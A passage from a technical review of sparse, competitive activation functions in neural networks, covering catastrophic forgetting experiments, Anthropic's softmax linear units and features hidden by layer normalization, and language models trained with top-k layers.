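French also expected sharpening to make networks generalise less well. A lookup table stores each entry separately, which prevents forgetting but also prevents generalisation to new cases.

### The dispute over local winner-take-all

In 2013 Srivastava and colleagues tested whether LWTA reduced forgetting. They trained networks on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9, and tested them again on 0 to 4. The LWTA networks had three layers of 500 pairs of units, and the comparison networks had three layers of 1,000 units.

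| Error on digits 0–4 | LWTA | ReLU | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on 5–9 | 1.55% | 1.30% | 1.38% |
| After training on 5–9 | 6.12% | 16.63% | 57.84% |

Before the final test, they restored the output weights saved after the first task, so the experiment measured forgetting in the hidden layers only. When units compete in pairs, two random patterns of winners share half their units on average, so the overlap calculation would suggest a worse result than LWTA achieved.

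Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, objected that this experiment used only one pair of tasks and one choice of training settings. They compared sigmoid, ReLU, LWTA and maxout units, each with and without dropout, and tried 25 random combinations of settings for each of the eight methods. Their three pairs of tasks were digits with the pixels shuffled in two ways, reviews of two kinds of Amazon product, and Amazon reviews followed by digits. For each method, they plotted the lowest error on the new task against the error on the old one.

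No activation function was consistently best. Without dropout, LWTA was the worst of the eight methods on the two kinds of review, but it had the lowest error on the new task when digits followed reviews. Dropout helped in every case. The best networks were often larger with dropout, which may explain part of its benefit, but on the dissimilar tasks they were usually smaller and dropout still reduced forgetting. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that LWTA is particularly resistant to forgetting in general. *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also found that LWTA performed about as well as ReLU, with maxout slightly ahead.

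### The fruit fly's fixed first layer

Much sparser competition has had better results. In the fruit-fly circuit, with 100 winners among 2,000 units, two random odours would share only five. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2023), in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning*, turned it into a classifier called FlyModel. Its first layer has fixed random weights, so it cannot forget. Only the weights w_ij from each unit i to each class j are learned:

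w_ij ← w_ij + βφ_i if j is the correct class, and w_ij stays the same otherwise.

Here φ_i is the unit's value after the competition and β is the learning rate. Shen and colleagues call this partial freezing, because an input changes only the weights from its winners to one class. The full rule also allows slow decay of all weights, which they switched off in their experiments.

They compared partial freezing with the perceptron rule, which also subtracts the input from the weights of a wrongly predicted class. Suppose three classes arrive in turn, each with one pattern: (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The perceptron first sets the weights for class 1 to (1, 0, 1, 0). It then misclassifies the second pattern as class 1, so it sets the weights for class 2 to (1, 1, 0, 0) and changes those for class 1 to (0, −1, 1, 0). The first pattern now scores 1 for both classes, so the network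 can no longer classify it. With partial freezing and β = 1, the weights for each class stay equal to its pattern, so every pattern scores 2 for its own class and 1 for the others.

Shen and colleagues proved that partial freezing learns to separate the classes if inputs are, on average, sufficiently more similar to their own class than to any other. Sparse coding helps create this separation. However, the method relies on another network to supply good features and does not learn its own.

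### A trainable sparse distributed memory

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, also trained the first layer. They built on Pentti Kanerva's 1988 model of memory, which writes each pattern to every storage location with a similar address and reads by adding up the contents of the locations near a query. In their network, the SDMLP, each hidden unit is one location, with its incoming weights as the address and its outgoing weights as the contents.

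The network has one hidden layer, no bias terms and no negative weights. It scales each input, and each unit's incoming weights, to length 1, so a unit's score depends only on the angle between them. It then subtracts the (k + 1)-th highest score from all the scores and sets negative results to zero:

y_i = max(0, a_i − a_(k+1)).

If the three highest scores are 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79 and k = 2, subtracting the third score from the top two gives outputs of 0.03 and 0.01. A new winner's output therefore starts from zero, which avoids the jumps of an ordinary top-k activation. To prevent dead units, k starts at the full width of the layer and falls gradually to its final value, so every unit first moves towards the data.

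Bricken and colleagues tested the SDMLP on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. A separate, frozen network first reduced each image to 256 numbers. They trained the SDMLP on ImageNet images in this form, reset its output weights, then trained it on each task for 2,000 passes through the data. They used no replay, and the SDMLP received no task labels, so it had to choose among all ten classes. A network that correctly classifies only images from the last task scores at most 20% if the classes are equally common.

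| Method | Final accuracy, 1,000 units | Final accuracy, 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | – | 21% |
| ReLU with dropout | 21% | – |
| Ordinary top-k, k = 10 | 29% | – |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 67% | 65% |
| Memory aware synapses (MAS) | 69% | 67% |
| SDMLP, k = 10 | 63% | 71% |
| SDMLP, k = 1 | 70% | – |
| FlyModel | 70% | 82% |
| SDMLP with EWC | 83% | 86% |
| All ten classes trained together | 93% | 93% |

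EWC and MAS estimate which weights mattered for earlier tasks and penalise changes to them, but both require a signal when a new task begins. EWC combines well with the SDMLP because competition limits which units change and EWC protects individual weights within those units. FlyModel was trained for only one pass per task, as its designers intended, so it had less opportunity to forget.

Dropout, the most reliable remedy in the 2013 comparison, made no difference in this harder setting. Ordinary top-k scored only eight points higher than ReLU with dropout. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of Bricken and colleagues' 1,000-unit SDMLP with k = 10.

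| Change | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Negative weights allowed | 57% |
| Winners keep their full scores | 38% |
| No gradual reduction of k | 35% |
| Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 23% |
| No scaling to length 1 | 20% |
| Bias terms in the hidden layer | 20% |
| Bias terms in the output layer | 20% |

Without scaling, 13 "greedy" units with very large weights won on many inputs from most classes, so each new task overwrote their weights. Bias terms in the hidden layer can give a unit the same advantage. In the output layer, the network learned large biases for the current task's classes, so it also assigned images from earlier tasks to those classes. Adam fails because its running averages of past gradients go out of date while a unit is inactive.

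Networks whose units specialised more also tended to forget less. Bricken and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each unit's wins were spread over the ten classes. A unit that wins equally often on all ten has an entropy of 2.30. The average, weighted by how often each unit won, was 0.99 for the SDMLP, 1.48 for ordinary top-k and 2.25 for ReLU. An entropy of 0.99 corresponds to winning equally often on about 2.7 classes, so even the SDMLP's units were not tied to a single class. They took these measurements after training on all five tasks, so the lower entropy could partly result from less overwriting.

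### Spreading out before the new data arrives

The overlap calculation implies that a wider layer should forget less, but extra units help only if new tasks use different units from earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the SDMLP with k = 10 improved from 63% to 71% with ten times as many units. On MNIST, trained directly on pixels without pretraining, it scored 53% at both widths, even though the overlap expected by chance fell from 0.1 to 0.01 units. Reducing k to 1 in the smaller network raised the MNIST score to 69%.

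Pretraining on ImageNet spreads the units over a wide range of images before the first CIFAR-10 task. Without it, the accuracy of the 1,000-unit SDMLP with k = 1 fell from 70% to 56%, but that of the 10,000-unit network with k = 10 rose from 71% to 77%, so a wide layer can do without this step. Even without this pretraining, the 256 input numbers came from a network trained on ImageNet, so the features were not limited to the classes seen so far.

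A smaller k generally reduced forgetting but also lowered accuracy on the ImageNet pretraining task, the kind of trade-off that French had expected. Using the method inside a deep network presents a more serious problem. When Bricken and colleagues trained the SDMLP together with the network that supplied its inputs, many units died and it failed to learn continually. They suspected this happened because the inputs kept changing after the units had settled.

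Information about the current task can make up for some of the overlap. *Avoiding Catastrophe* combined sparse activations with extra inputs to each unit, modelled on a neuron's dendrites. The combination was significantly more accurate than either part alone on up to 100 versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels. But the method uses task labels, and Bricken and colleagues found that its accuracy on MNIST was only 20% when all ten digits were possible answers.

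### Sparse updates in language models

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one middle layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, four lookups each select the 32 slots whose keys best match the input and sum their values, weighted by how well the keys match. A slot is much like a unit in a very wide top-k layer, and two random sets of 32 slots would share 0.001 slots on average.

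Training all the selected slots on new facts still caused catastrophic forgetting. Many inputs used some of these slots for general purposes, such as predicting syntax. A batch of 64 sequences of 64 tokens also makes up to 524,288 selections, so it can reach a large part of the memory even though each token uses very little of it.

Lin and colleagues therefore updated only the slots that were specific to the new data. They gave each slot i the score

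(share of the batch's selections that went to slot i) × log((|B| + 1) / (B_i + 1)),

where |B| is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text, 1,000 in their experiments, and B_i is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that appears in all 1,000 scores zero, however often the new data uses it. The model still reads from every selected slot, but only the 500 with the highest scores learn.

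They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and by 11% with the selective method, which learned the new facts at least as well. The selective method used plain gradient descent and the others used AdamW, a variant of Adam, but it still caused less forgetting when all three used AdamW. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds similar memory layers to models that have already finished pretraining, and also reports minimal forgetting.

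Competition between larger parts of a model has had a smaller effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) compared a model that selects 3 of 24 experts in each layer with a dense model of similar initial quality. Chu and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on books, mathematics, code and German, without replaying any of the original training data. The two models learned the new material about equally well, but the dense model forgot 21% more of its original training data. The researchers also froze the weights that choose the experts, so selection alone may not explain the difference. Their own design, which selects attention weights as well as experts, forgot 3% less than the mixture-of-experts model. When a quarter of the training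 text came from the original data, all three models forgot about 70% less but gained about 6% less on the new material.

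## Softmax linear units and features hidden by layer normalization

If a unit wins on only a few kinds of input, it should also be easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this idea in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), using language models with up to 50 billion parameters. They wanted more units whose meaning a person could recognise, without making the model's predictions worse. The competition between units is soft, so losing units keep small values instead of dropping to zero.

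### Multiplying each score by its share

Many language models of the time used GELU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is close to 1 for a high score, so the unit passes on nearly all of it, whatever the other units do. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all d units in the layer:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / (exp(x_1) + … + exp(x_d)).

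A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each score by its softmax. Panousis and colleagues use the same fraction as the probability of winning a random draw, but SoLU doesn't draw a winner. For the scores (4, 1, 4, 1), the softmax is about 48% for each high score and 2% for each low one, so the output is about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The high scores are four times as large as the low scores, and the high outputs are about 80 times as large as the low outputs.

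SoLU's effect on features spread over several units matters more. The scores (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have Euclidean length 4. SoLU turns them into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with lengths of 3.8 and 1, so a feature on a single unit keeps nearly all its strength while one spread evenly over four units loses three-quarters of it. Training should therefore favour features that line up with units over features in superposition.

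A unit in a real layer needs a much higher score to dominate. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) examined a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 units in each hidden layer. If one unit scored 4 and all the others 0, its share would be less than 2%, because each score of 0 still adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. The unit would need to score just over 8 to get half.

In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues divided each layer among several processors and applied the softmax separately to each part. Each unit therefore competed only with the others in its part, as in LWTA, though with far more of them. In informal tests, splitting the softmax made no substantial difference to performance or interpretability.

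### An expensive competition and a cheap repair

SoLU alone seemed to make units much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues had expected some loss in performance if ordinary networks rely on superposition.

They found that adding a layer normalization directly after SoLU removed the loss. Layer normalization is a standard step that puts a layer's values on a common scale. In the simple form used in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025), it computes

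LN(v)_i = (v_i − μ) / s,

where μ is the mean of the layer's values for the current input and s is their standard deviation. Most models then also scale and shift each unit's value by learned amounts.

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 1 to 64 layers, with and without the combination of SoLU and normalization. Each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Prediction errors ranged from 1.6 to 3, and the difference between SoLU and ordinary models was usually at most about 0.01. On tests of specific skills, SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, but there was no overall trend. SoLU models took less than 1% longer to train. They used the ordinary models' training settings without tuning, so the comparison may slightly understate how well they can perform.

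### Why normalization lets features through

Elhage and colleagues added the normalization because they thought it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later concluded that at least part of the improvement may have an undesirable cause, which can be derived with a short calculation.

If every value in a layer is multiplied by the same positive number α, the mean and the standard deviation are multiplied by α too, and α cancels:

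LN(αv) = LN(v).

The softmax denominator is such a number. Call it Z = exp(x_1) + … + exp(x_d). It is the same for every unit in the layer, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x)).

The later layers therefore receive the same values as if each unit had computed x · exp(x) on its own and the layer had then been normalized. (Implementations add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, so the match is very slightly inexact.) The table shows the effect on three sets of scores.

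| Scores | After SoLU | Length | After normalization | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 4, 0) | (0.04, 0.04, 3.58, 0) | 3.6 | (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60) | 2 |

SoLU shrinks the pattern in the second row, which two units share, to about a seventh of the length of the first. Normalization brings both to length 2, because it makes the squares of the four values average 1, so they sum to 4. Only a pattern with the same value in every unit, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), would disappear, since subtracting the mean leaves all zeros.

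In the third row, the shared pattern appears together with a strongly active third unit. After normalization, the first two units differ from the inactive fourth unit by only 0.03, compared with a difference of 2 from the inactive units in the second row. The shared feature therefore has almost no effect on the next layer. This happens because the function x · exp(x) turns a score of 4 into 218 but a score of 1 into only 2.7. The largest value then determines the standard deviation by which all the others are divided.

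This fits the two tiers of features that Elhage and colleagues proposed. First-tier features line up with units and dominate whenever they are present. Second-tier features are spread over many units and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active. A network can then use both kinds, as long as they are rarely needed at the same time.

The calculation also means that the softmax denominator affects only the activations before the extra normalization. Elhage and colleagues interpreted these activations, in which spread-out features look negligible. They note that one could train an equivalent model with x · exp(x) and switch to SoLU afterwards. Units inside the model still compete because x · exp(x) is steep and because the normalization scales their activations to a fixed total length, which they must share.

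### A blinded comparison of 660 units

To test whether the units were easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes: 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 units at random from each of these ten models, and another 60 from a 16-layer control model that had the extra normalization but not SoLU.

Some of the researchers evaluated the units without knowing which model each came from. For each unit, they saw about 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, chosen because the unit was strongly active on them. The unit's activity was highlighted in shades of red. They had one to two minutes to look for a rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. If one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, they marked the unit as interpretable.

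In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of units were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 units per model, chance alone would typically shift such a difference by about nine points, so the gain in the largest model could be noise. The 25-point gain in the smaller models is much harder to explain by chance because it appeared at four different sizes.

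Elhage and colleagues did not know why the largest model benefited less. Its units seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, which an evaluator might not recognise in two minutes. Or something about training very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect. The 40-layer model, with about 12 billion parameters, still showed a large gain.

The control model's score was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models. Normalization may therefore account for a good part of the improvement, perhaps because it also makes units compete, since one very large value shrinks all the others. But the control's score differs from each of the other two by only about 12 points, which is not much larger than the expected noise, so a single control of 60 units cannot show precisely how much of the improvement comes from normalization.

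The choice of passages may also have helped SoLU. A unit's value before normalization depends on its share of the softmax, so it is highest on passages where the unit scores high and other units score low. Evaluators therefore mostly saw passages where the unit dominated. A passage where several units scored equally high would rank lower, even if the unit contributed to the model's prediction there. This ranking could explain some of the measured gain without any change in what the units represent.

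The evaluators also applied different standards. Two found about 40% of the ordinary units interpretable, while the third, who was less willing to ignore small activations, found only about 20%. All three found about 60% of the SoLU units interpretable. None of them saw passages chosen to contain the suspected pattern without activating the unit, so they would probably not have noticed if a unit responded to only some phrases about music.

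### What small activations contain

In a later note on their paper, Elhage and colleagues said they no longer consider this test a good guide for choosing an architecture. Looking at a unit's strongest activations shows only whether it has one meaning when it is strongly active. They had hoped that units that pass the test would usually have one meaning at lower activations too, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to make strong activations clear.

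Evidence from other models supports the caveat. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of a single neuron's activation, so passages that activate a neuron weakly can concern something other than those that activate it most strongly. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, ordinary neurons matched transcoder features only at their strongest activations.

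With SoLU, small activations may also carry hidden features that normalization restores. Before normalization, the first unit in the table above has a value of 3.79 for its own feature, about ten times its value of 0.37 for the feature it shares with the second unit. After normalization, the values are 1.73 and 1. Someone who looked only at the values before normalization could easily dismiss the shared feature as noise, although the next layer receives it at more than half the strength of the unit's own feature.

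Elhage and colleagues looked for this effect by collecting passages at many levels of activation, before and after normalization. Units that had seemed interpretable responded to many more passages that did not fit their apparent meaning after normalization, particularly at weaker activations.

One of the researchers then looked more closely at a single unit, which responded to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated passages were much more common after normalization than before it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the check was informal, not blinded and covered only one unit, but they considered the effect too striking to dismiss.

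### Attempts to find the hidden features

The check shows that weak, unrelated activations grow relative to strong ones, but it does not show that the model uses them. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind SoLU, proposed more direct tests in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* (2023). One is to look for units with small values before normalization but a large effect on the predicted word. Another is to look for words on which the whole hidden layer has a large effect but no single unit does.

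Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tried these tests on a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon. A one-layer model is convenient because its hidden layer affects the output directly. They took the smallest 10% of activations on each prompt, removed the corresponding values after normalization and measured how much the model's error changed. No group of small but important activations stood out.

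They also identified positions in the text where the hidden layer mattered but no unit was much more active than average. If the hypothesis were correct, normalization would amplify the values at these positions more than at others, but they found no difference. They concluded that they had no compelling evidence for hidden features and that the question remained open.

These tests could easily have missed the effect. If a feature is spread over hundreds of units, removing any one of them should change little. The second test used the ratio of the mean values before and after normalization, which is a poor measure of amplification because normalization sets the mean to zero before any learned adjustment. Comparing standard deviations would have been more informative. Bagiński and colleagues also warn that they worked quickly and did not check their results carefully.

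Another test compared whole layers instead of units. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Brown, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small language model to the later layers of another. They trained only a linear layer between the two parts, then measured the combined model's error. If the early layers supply what the later ones need, the error should stay low.

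Brown and colleagues used models with three and four layers. Attaching early SoLU layers to later GELU layers gave a larger error than attaching early GELU layers to later SoLU layers, at every connection point they tried. Joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GELU model to itself, so SoLU layers were not simply harder to connect. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers in a way that ordinary performance tests do not detect. If so, normalization may not restore everything that the competition removes. But the models had only 9 to 13 million parameters, and the researchers did not identify which features were missing.

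### The case for SoLU despite the hidden features

Elhage and colleagues call SoLU a "double-edged sword" because they suspect that it makes some features easy to study and others harder to find than in an ordinary model. Researchers who looked only at the clear units could wrongly believe that they understood the whole layer. Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU an improvement, because they could understand many more units than before.

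The gain was greatest in the first hidden layers, where the researchers had previously made almost no progress despite considerable effort. In SoLU models, they found that many early units combined pieces of words or distinguished different uses of the same piece. Three units responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responded to it in English. Units in the middle layers represented more abstract ideas, such as a number that counts people. Late units helped write out words piece by piece. One was active on "n" and made "app" more likely as the next piece, as in "nappies".

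In the one-layer model, they could check their interpretation of a unit against its effect on the output. One unit was active on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. Its outgoing weights raised the probability of random-looking strings of upper- and lowercase letters and lowered the probability of English words. The unit's effect on the prediction matched the texts that activated it, which is stronger evidence for the interpretation than a two-minute look at highlighted passages.

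Elhage and colleagues also treated the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came when normalization made superposition possible again. Part of the recovery could instead have come from a better scale for the activations, the simpler explanation they first had in mind.

SoLU did not become a standard part of language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU models as uncommon, which limits how much their units can teach us about the models people use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name the features hidden by normalization as the method's main limitation. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by setting most of its weights to zero, because a network constrained at only one step can still compress its features elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers later turned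 to sparse autoencoders, after finding that even a single active unit could have several meanings.

### Zeros that no rescaling can restore

With a top-k activation, layer normalization cannot amplify small differences between suppressed units in the way it can with SoLU. For the scores (1, 1, 4, 0) and k = 1, top-k outputs (0, 0, 4, 0). The first two units scored higher than the fourth, but all three become exactly zero. Normalization then turns each of them into −0.58, and no later multiplication can separate them. SoLU preserves a small difference between the first two units and the fourth.

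The contrast is sharper when the shared feature appears alone. For the scores (1, 1, 0, 0) and k = 1, with the tie going to the first unit, top-k outputs (1, 0, 0, 0). After normalization, this is identical to the result for (4, 0, 0, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for the shared feature as for the first unit's own feature. With k = 2, top-k keeps both units and preserves the shared feature. A network with a top-k layer can therefore still use a combinatorial code, but every unit that takes part must be among the k winners. Normalization may amplify a weak winner, but it cannot restore a unit that top-k has set to zero.

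The zeros also remove the gradient that SoLU preserves. The slope of x · exp(x) is (1 + x) · exp(x), which is about 273 at a score of 4 and 5.4 at a score of 1. Before accounting for normalization, a SoLU unit with a score of 1 therefore receives a gradient about one-fiftieth as large as that of a unit with a score of 4.

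## Language models trained with top-k layers

Since SoLU, two research groups have trained language models with a true top-k activation, each applying it in a different part of the network.

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to get scores for many units, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the hidden state.

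Takahashi and colleagues apply top-k to the hidden state. With k = 64 and 1,024 coordinates, the next layer receives 64 kept values and 960 zeros for each token. Korznikov and colleagues apply top-k to the units inside each MLP and leave the hidden state dense.

The first design constrains everything that passes from one sparse layer to the next, while the second constrains one step of the calculation. Features can still overlap in the second design's hidden state, because the vectors of the main model's 8,192 units per layer share 256 coordinates. The first design, however, has few units. Its vocabulary contains 32,000 tokens, so a model with 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates must use combinations of units just to tell the tokens apart.

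### Sparse hidden states and their cost

Takahashi and colleagues trained models with 8, 16 and 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. They introduced the competition gradually over the first fifth of training and did not apply it to the last two layers. The table compares their 24-layer models with ordinary ones of the same width. Perplexity measures prediction error. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

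| Test | Chance | Ordinary, width 1,024 | Top-k, width 1,024 | Ordinary, width 2,048 | Top-k, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out training text | – | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia text | – | 15.99 | 25.93 | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | near 0 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 38.8 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25 | 56.3 | 30.5 | 64.1 | 32.6 |
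| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | about 25 | 24.1 | 22.6 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 25 | 32.1 | 26.0 | 37.5 | 27.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 25 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 50 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 53.2 | 52.3 |

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the competition "does not materially degrade" performance and describe the differences at width 2,048 as just a few points, but the table doesn't support this. The top-k models lose 26 and 31 points on ARC-Easy and 6 and 10 points on HellaSwag, which leaves them not far above chance on both. The scores that stay level are mostly on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, where the ordinary models are also close to chance, so the competition had little room to lower them. The only real exception is LAMBADA, where the top-k model is slightly better at width 1,024 but worse at width 2,048.

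An ordinary model of width 1,024 with only 8 layers has a perplexity of 14.67, slightly lower than that of the 24-layer top-k model, and answers 50% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly.

Doubling the width roughly makes up for the top-k model's worse perplexity. The top-k model of width 2,048 has a perplexity of 11.63, compared with 11.76 for the ordinary model of width 1,024. This is the basis for the paper's claim of a favourable trade between sparsity and size. However, the narrower ordinary model scores 24 points higher on ARC-Easy and has a perplexity of 16 on Wikipedia text, compared with 22 for the top-k model. The top-k models seem to lose more on text and tasks that differ from their training data, and perplexity on the training distribution does not measure this loss.

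The accuracy figures deserve some caution in both directions. In a further test with 8-layer models, Takahashi and colleagues varied k, and all six accuracies listed for k = 128 are identical to those of the ordinary model. Those for k = 8 are identical to those for k = 64. At least some of these rows must be copying errors. The perplexities all differ, and they show something unexpected:

| Coordinates kept, of 1,024 | Perplexity |
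|---|---|
| All (ordinary model) | 14.67 |
| 512 | 15.81 |
| 128 | 15.91 |
| 64 | 16.13 |
| 16 | 17.32 |
| 8 | 18.75 |

Perplexity rises by 1.46 points from the ordinary model to k = 64, and 1.14 points of that increase are already present at k = 512, when half the coordinates remain. Most of the increase therefore can't come from having only a few winners. It may come from the activation function used with the selection, or from the jumps when winners change, but no experiment separates the two. Below k = 64, the number of winners matters much more.

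The last layers are the most sensitive to competition. Perplexity was 19.40 with competition in all eight layers, 17.06 with the last layer left dense, and 16.13 with the last two left dense. This makes sense because the model has to rank all 32,000 possible next tokens using only 64 numbers in the final hidden state.

### Token entropy

To measure how specialised the units are, Takahashi and colleagues calculate p_d, the share of a unit's activity that falls on each token d of the vocabulary. The unit's token entropy is

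H = −Σ p_d log p_d,

summed over the vocabulary. A unit that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, a unit that divides its activity evenly among four tokens has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.4, and one that divides it evenly among all 32,000 has about 10.4.

In the ordinary 24-layer model, the average was 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers, dropped sharply around the sixth and then climbed back to between 8 and 9. In the top-k models, it was lower at width 2,048 than at width 1,024, and stayed between 6 and 7 until it jumped in the last two layers, which have no competition. Because this jump occurs within a single model, it is good evidence that the competition causes the difference.

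Lower entropy may not mean clearer units, because much of the drop could follow from the zeros alone. At width 1,024, a unit wins on average for one token in 16. If it responded equally to 2,000 random tokens, one-sixteenth of the vocabulary, its entropy would be log 2,000, or 7.6. At width 2,048, the same calculation gives 1,000 tokens and an entropy of 6.9. The measured values are only somewhat lower, if the paper uses natural logarithms. A unit with an entropy of 6.5 still spreads its activity as widely as one that responds equally to 665 tokens. Token entropy also ignores context, so a unit that marks the end of an argument in any wording would have a high entropy even if its meaning were clear.

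A second measure, semantic entropy, is meant to show whether the tokens with high average activation in a unit resemble one another. It compares every pair of these tokens by the angle between their embeddings (the vectors with which the model represents them) and calculates how widely the similarities are scattered. Lower scores are meant to indicate closer resemblance. The ordinary model scored 4.3 to 4.4, and the top-k models 3.0 to 3.7. But similarities that are close to each other lower the score whether they are high or low. Unrelated words tend to have similarities near zero, so a unit that responds only to unrelated words could also score low.

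### The "work" unit

Takahashi and colleagues found units with recognisable themes by looking for low semantic entropy. One was coordinate 894 in layer 22, which responds to the word "work". They tested its effect by adding a constant between 5 and 30 to its value at every token while the model continued "Once upon a time". The unmodified model began a story about two brothers, but with the constant added it wrote about a power plant and an engine "driven by the power of a huge drive".

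The unit clearly influences the output, though the text is more about machinery than about jobs and soon repeats itself. A unit for numbers produced "seventeen: from the five: Three from the five five". One for science worked better, giving a readable story about a young man from Kiev who visits some scientists. The researchers chose and labelled these four units by hand, and the paper prints one sample for each. It doesn't report how often steering succeeds or how much it reduces fluency.

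This design has a clearer advantage for following a unit through training. Each coordinate keeps its position across layers and checkpoints, so researchers don't need to match up units afterwards. In the first thousand training steps, coordinate 894 responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. Part of this spread may simply be a value that later layers pass along, since each layer adds to the hidden state it receives.

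### Trading width for fewer winners

Korznikov and colleagues made the opposite choice, with many more units and much simpler text. Their models have five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The MLP in each layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x)),

where x is the hidden state. Row i of V_in determines what unit i responds to, and column i of V_out is the vector it contributes when it wins.

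They trained one model for every combination of seven widths and five settings of k, 35 in all, each on about 4.9 billion tokens. The width is M × 256 units, with M = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The settings of k are 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit. The prediction error L (the logarithm of perplexity) approximately follows

L = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × k^−0.015.

Both exponents are negative, so the error falls as the layer gets wider and as more units win. Width has the larger effect for the same proportional change. If k is lowered, M must grow in proportion to k^−0.39 to keep the error constant, where 0.39 is the ratio of k's exponent to M's. Cutting the number of winners from 64 to 8 therefore requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide (8^0.39). For example, the formula gives an error of 1.44 both for a layer with about 3,600 units and 64 winners and for one with 8,192 units and 8 winners. The ends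 of the 95% confidence intervals for the two exponents give factors from 1.9 to 3.0.

The formula explains 94% of the variation among the 35 models, but it predicts the effect of k less precisely than this suggests. At M = 32, it predicts that going from 64 winners to 8 raises the error by about 0.04, but its prediction for the model with 8 winners, 1.44, is 0.025 below the measured error of 1.466. All the models were trained with the same random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the error varies from run to run.

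The top-k model's size disadvantage is greater against a model with no competition. The dense model that reached about the same error had M = 4, or 1,024 units per layer, while the top-k model needed eight times as many units and MLP weights. Korznikov and colleagues consider this increase practical at larger scale, because mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLPs by factors of 8 to 64 without a proportional rise in computation. This is an extrapolation, since all 35 models have a hidden state of 256 coordinates and the formula doesn't show how the trade-off changes as the rest of the network grows.

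### Scoring single units

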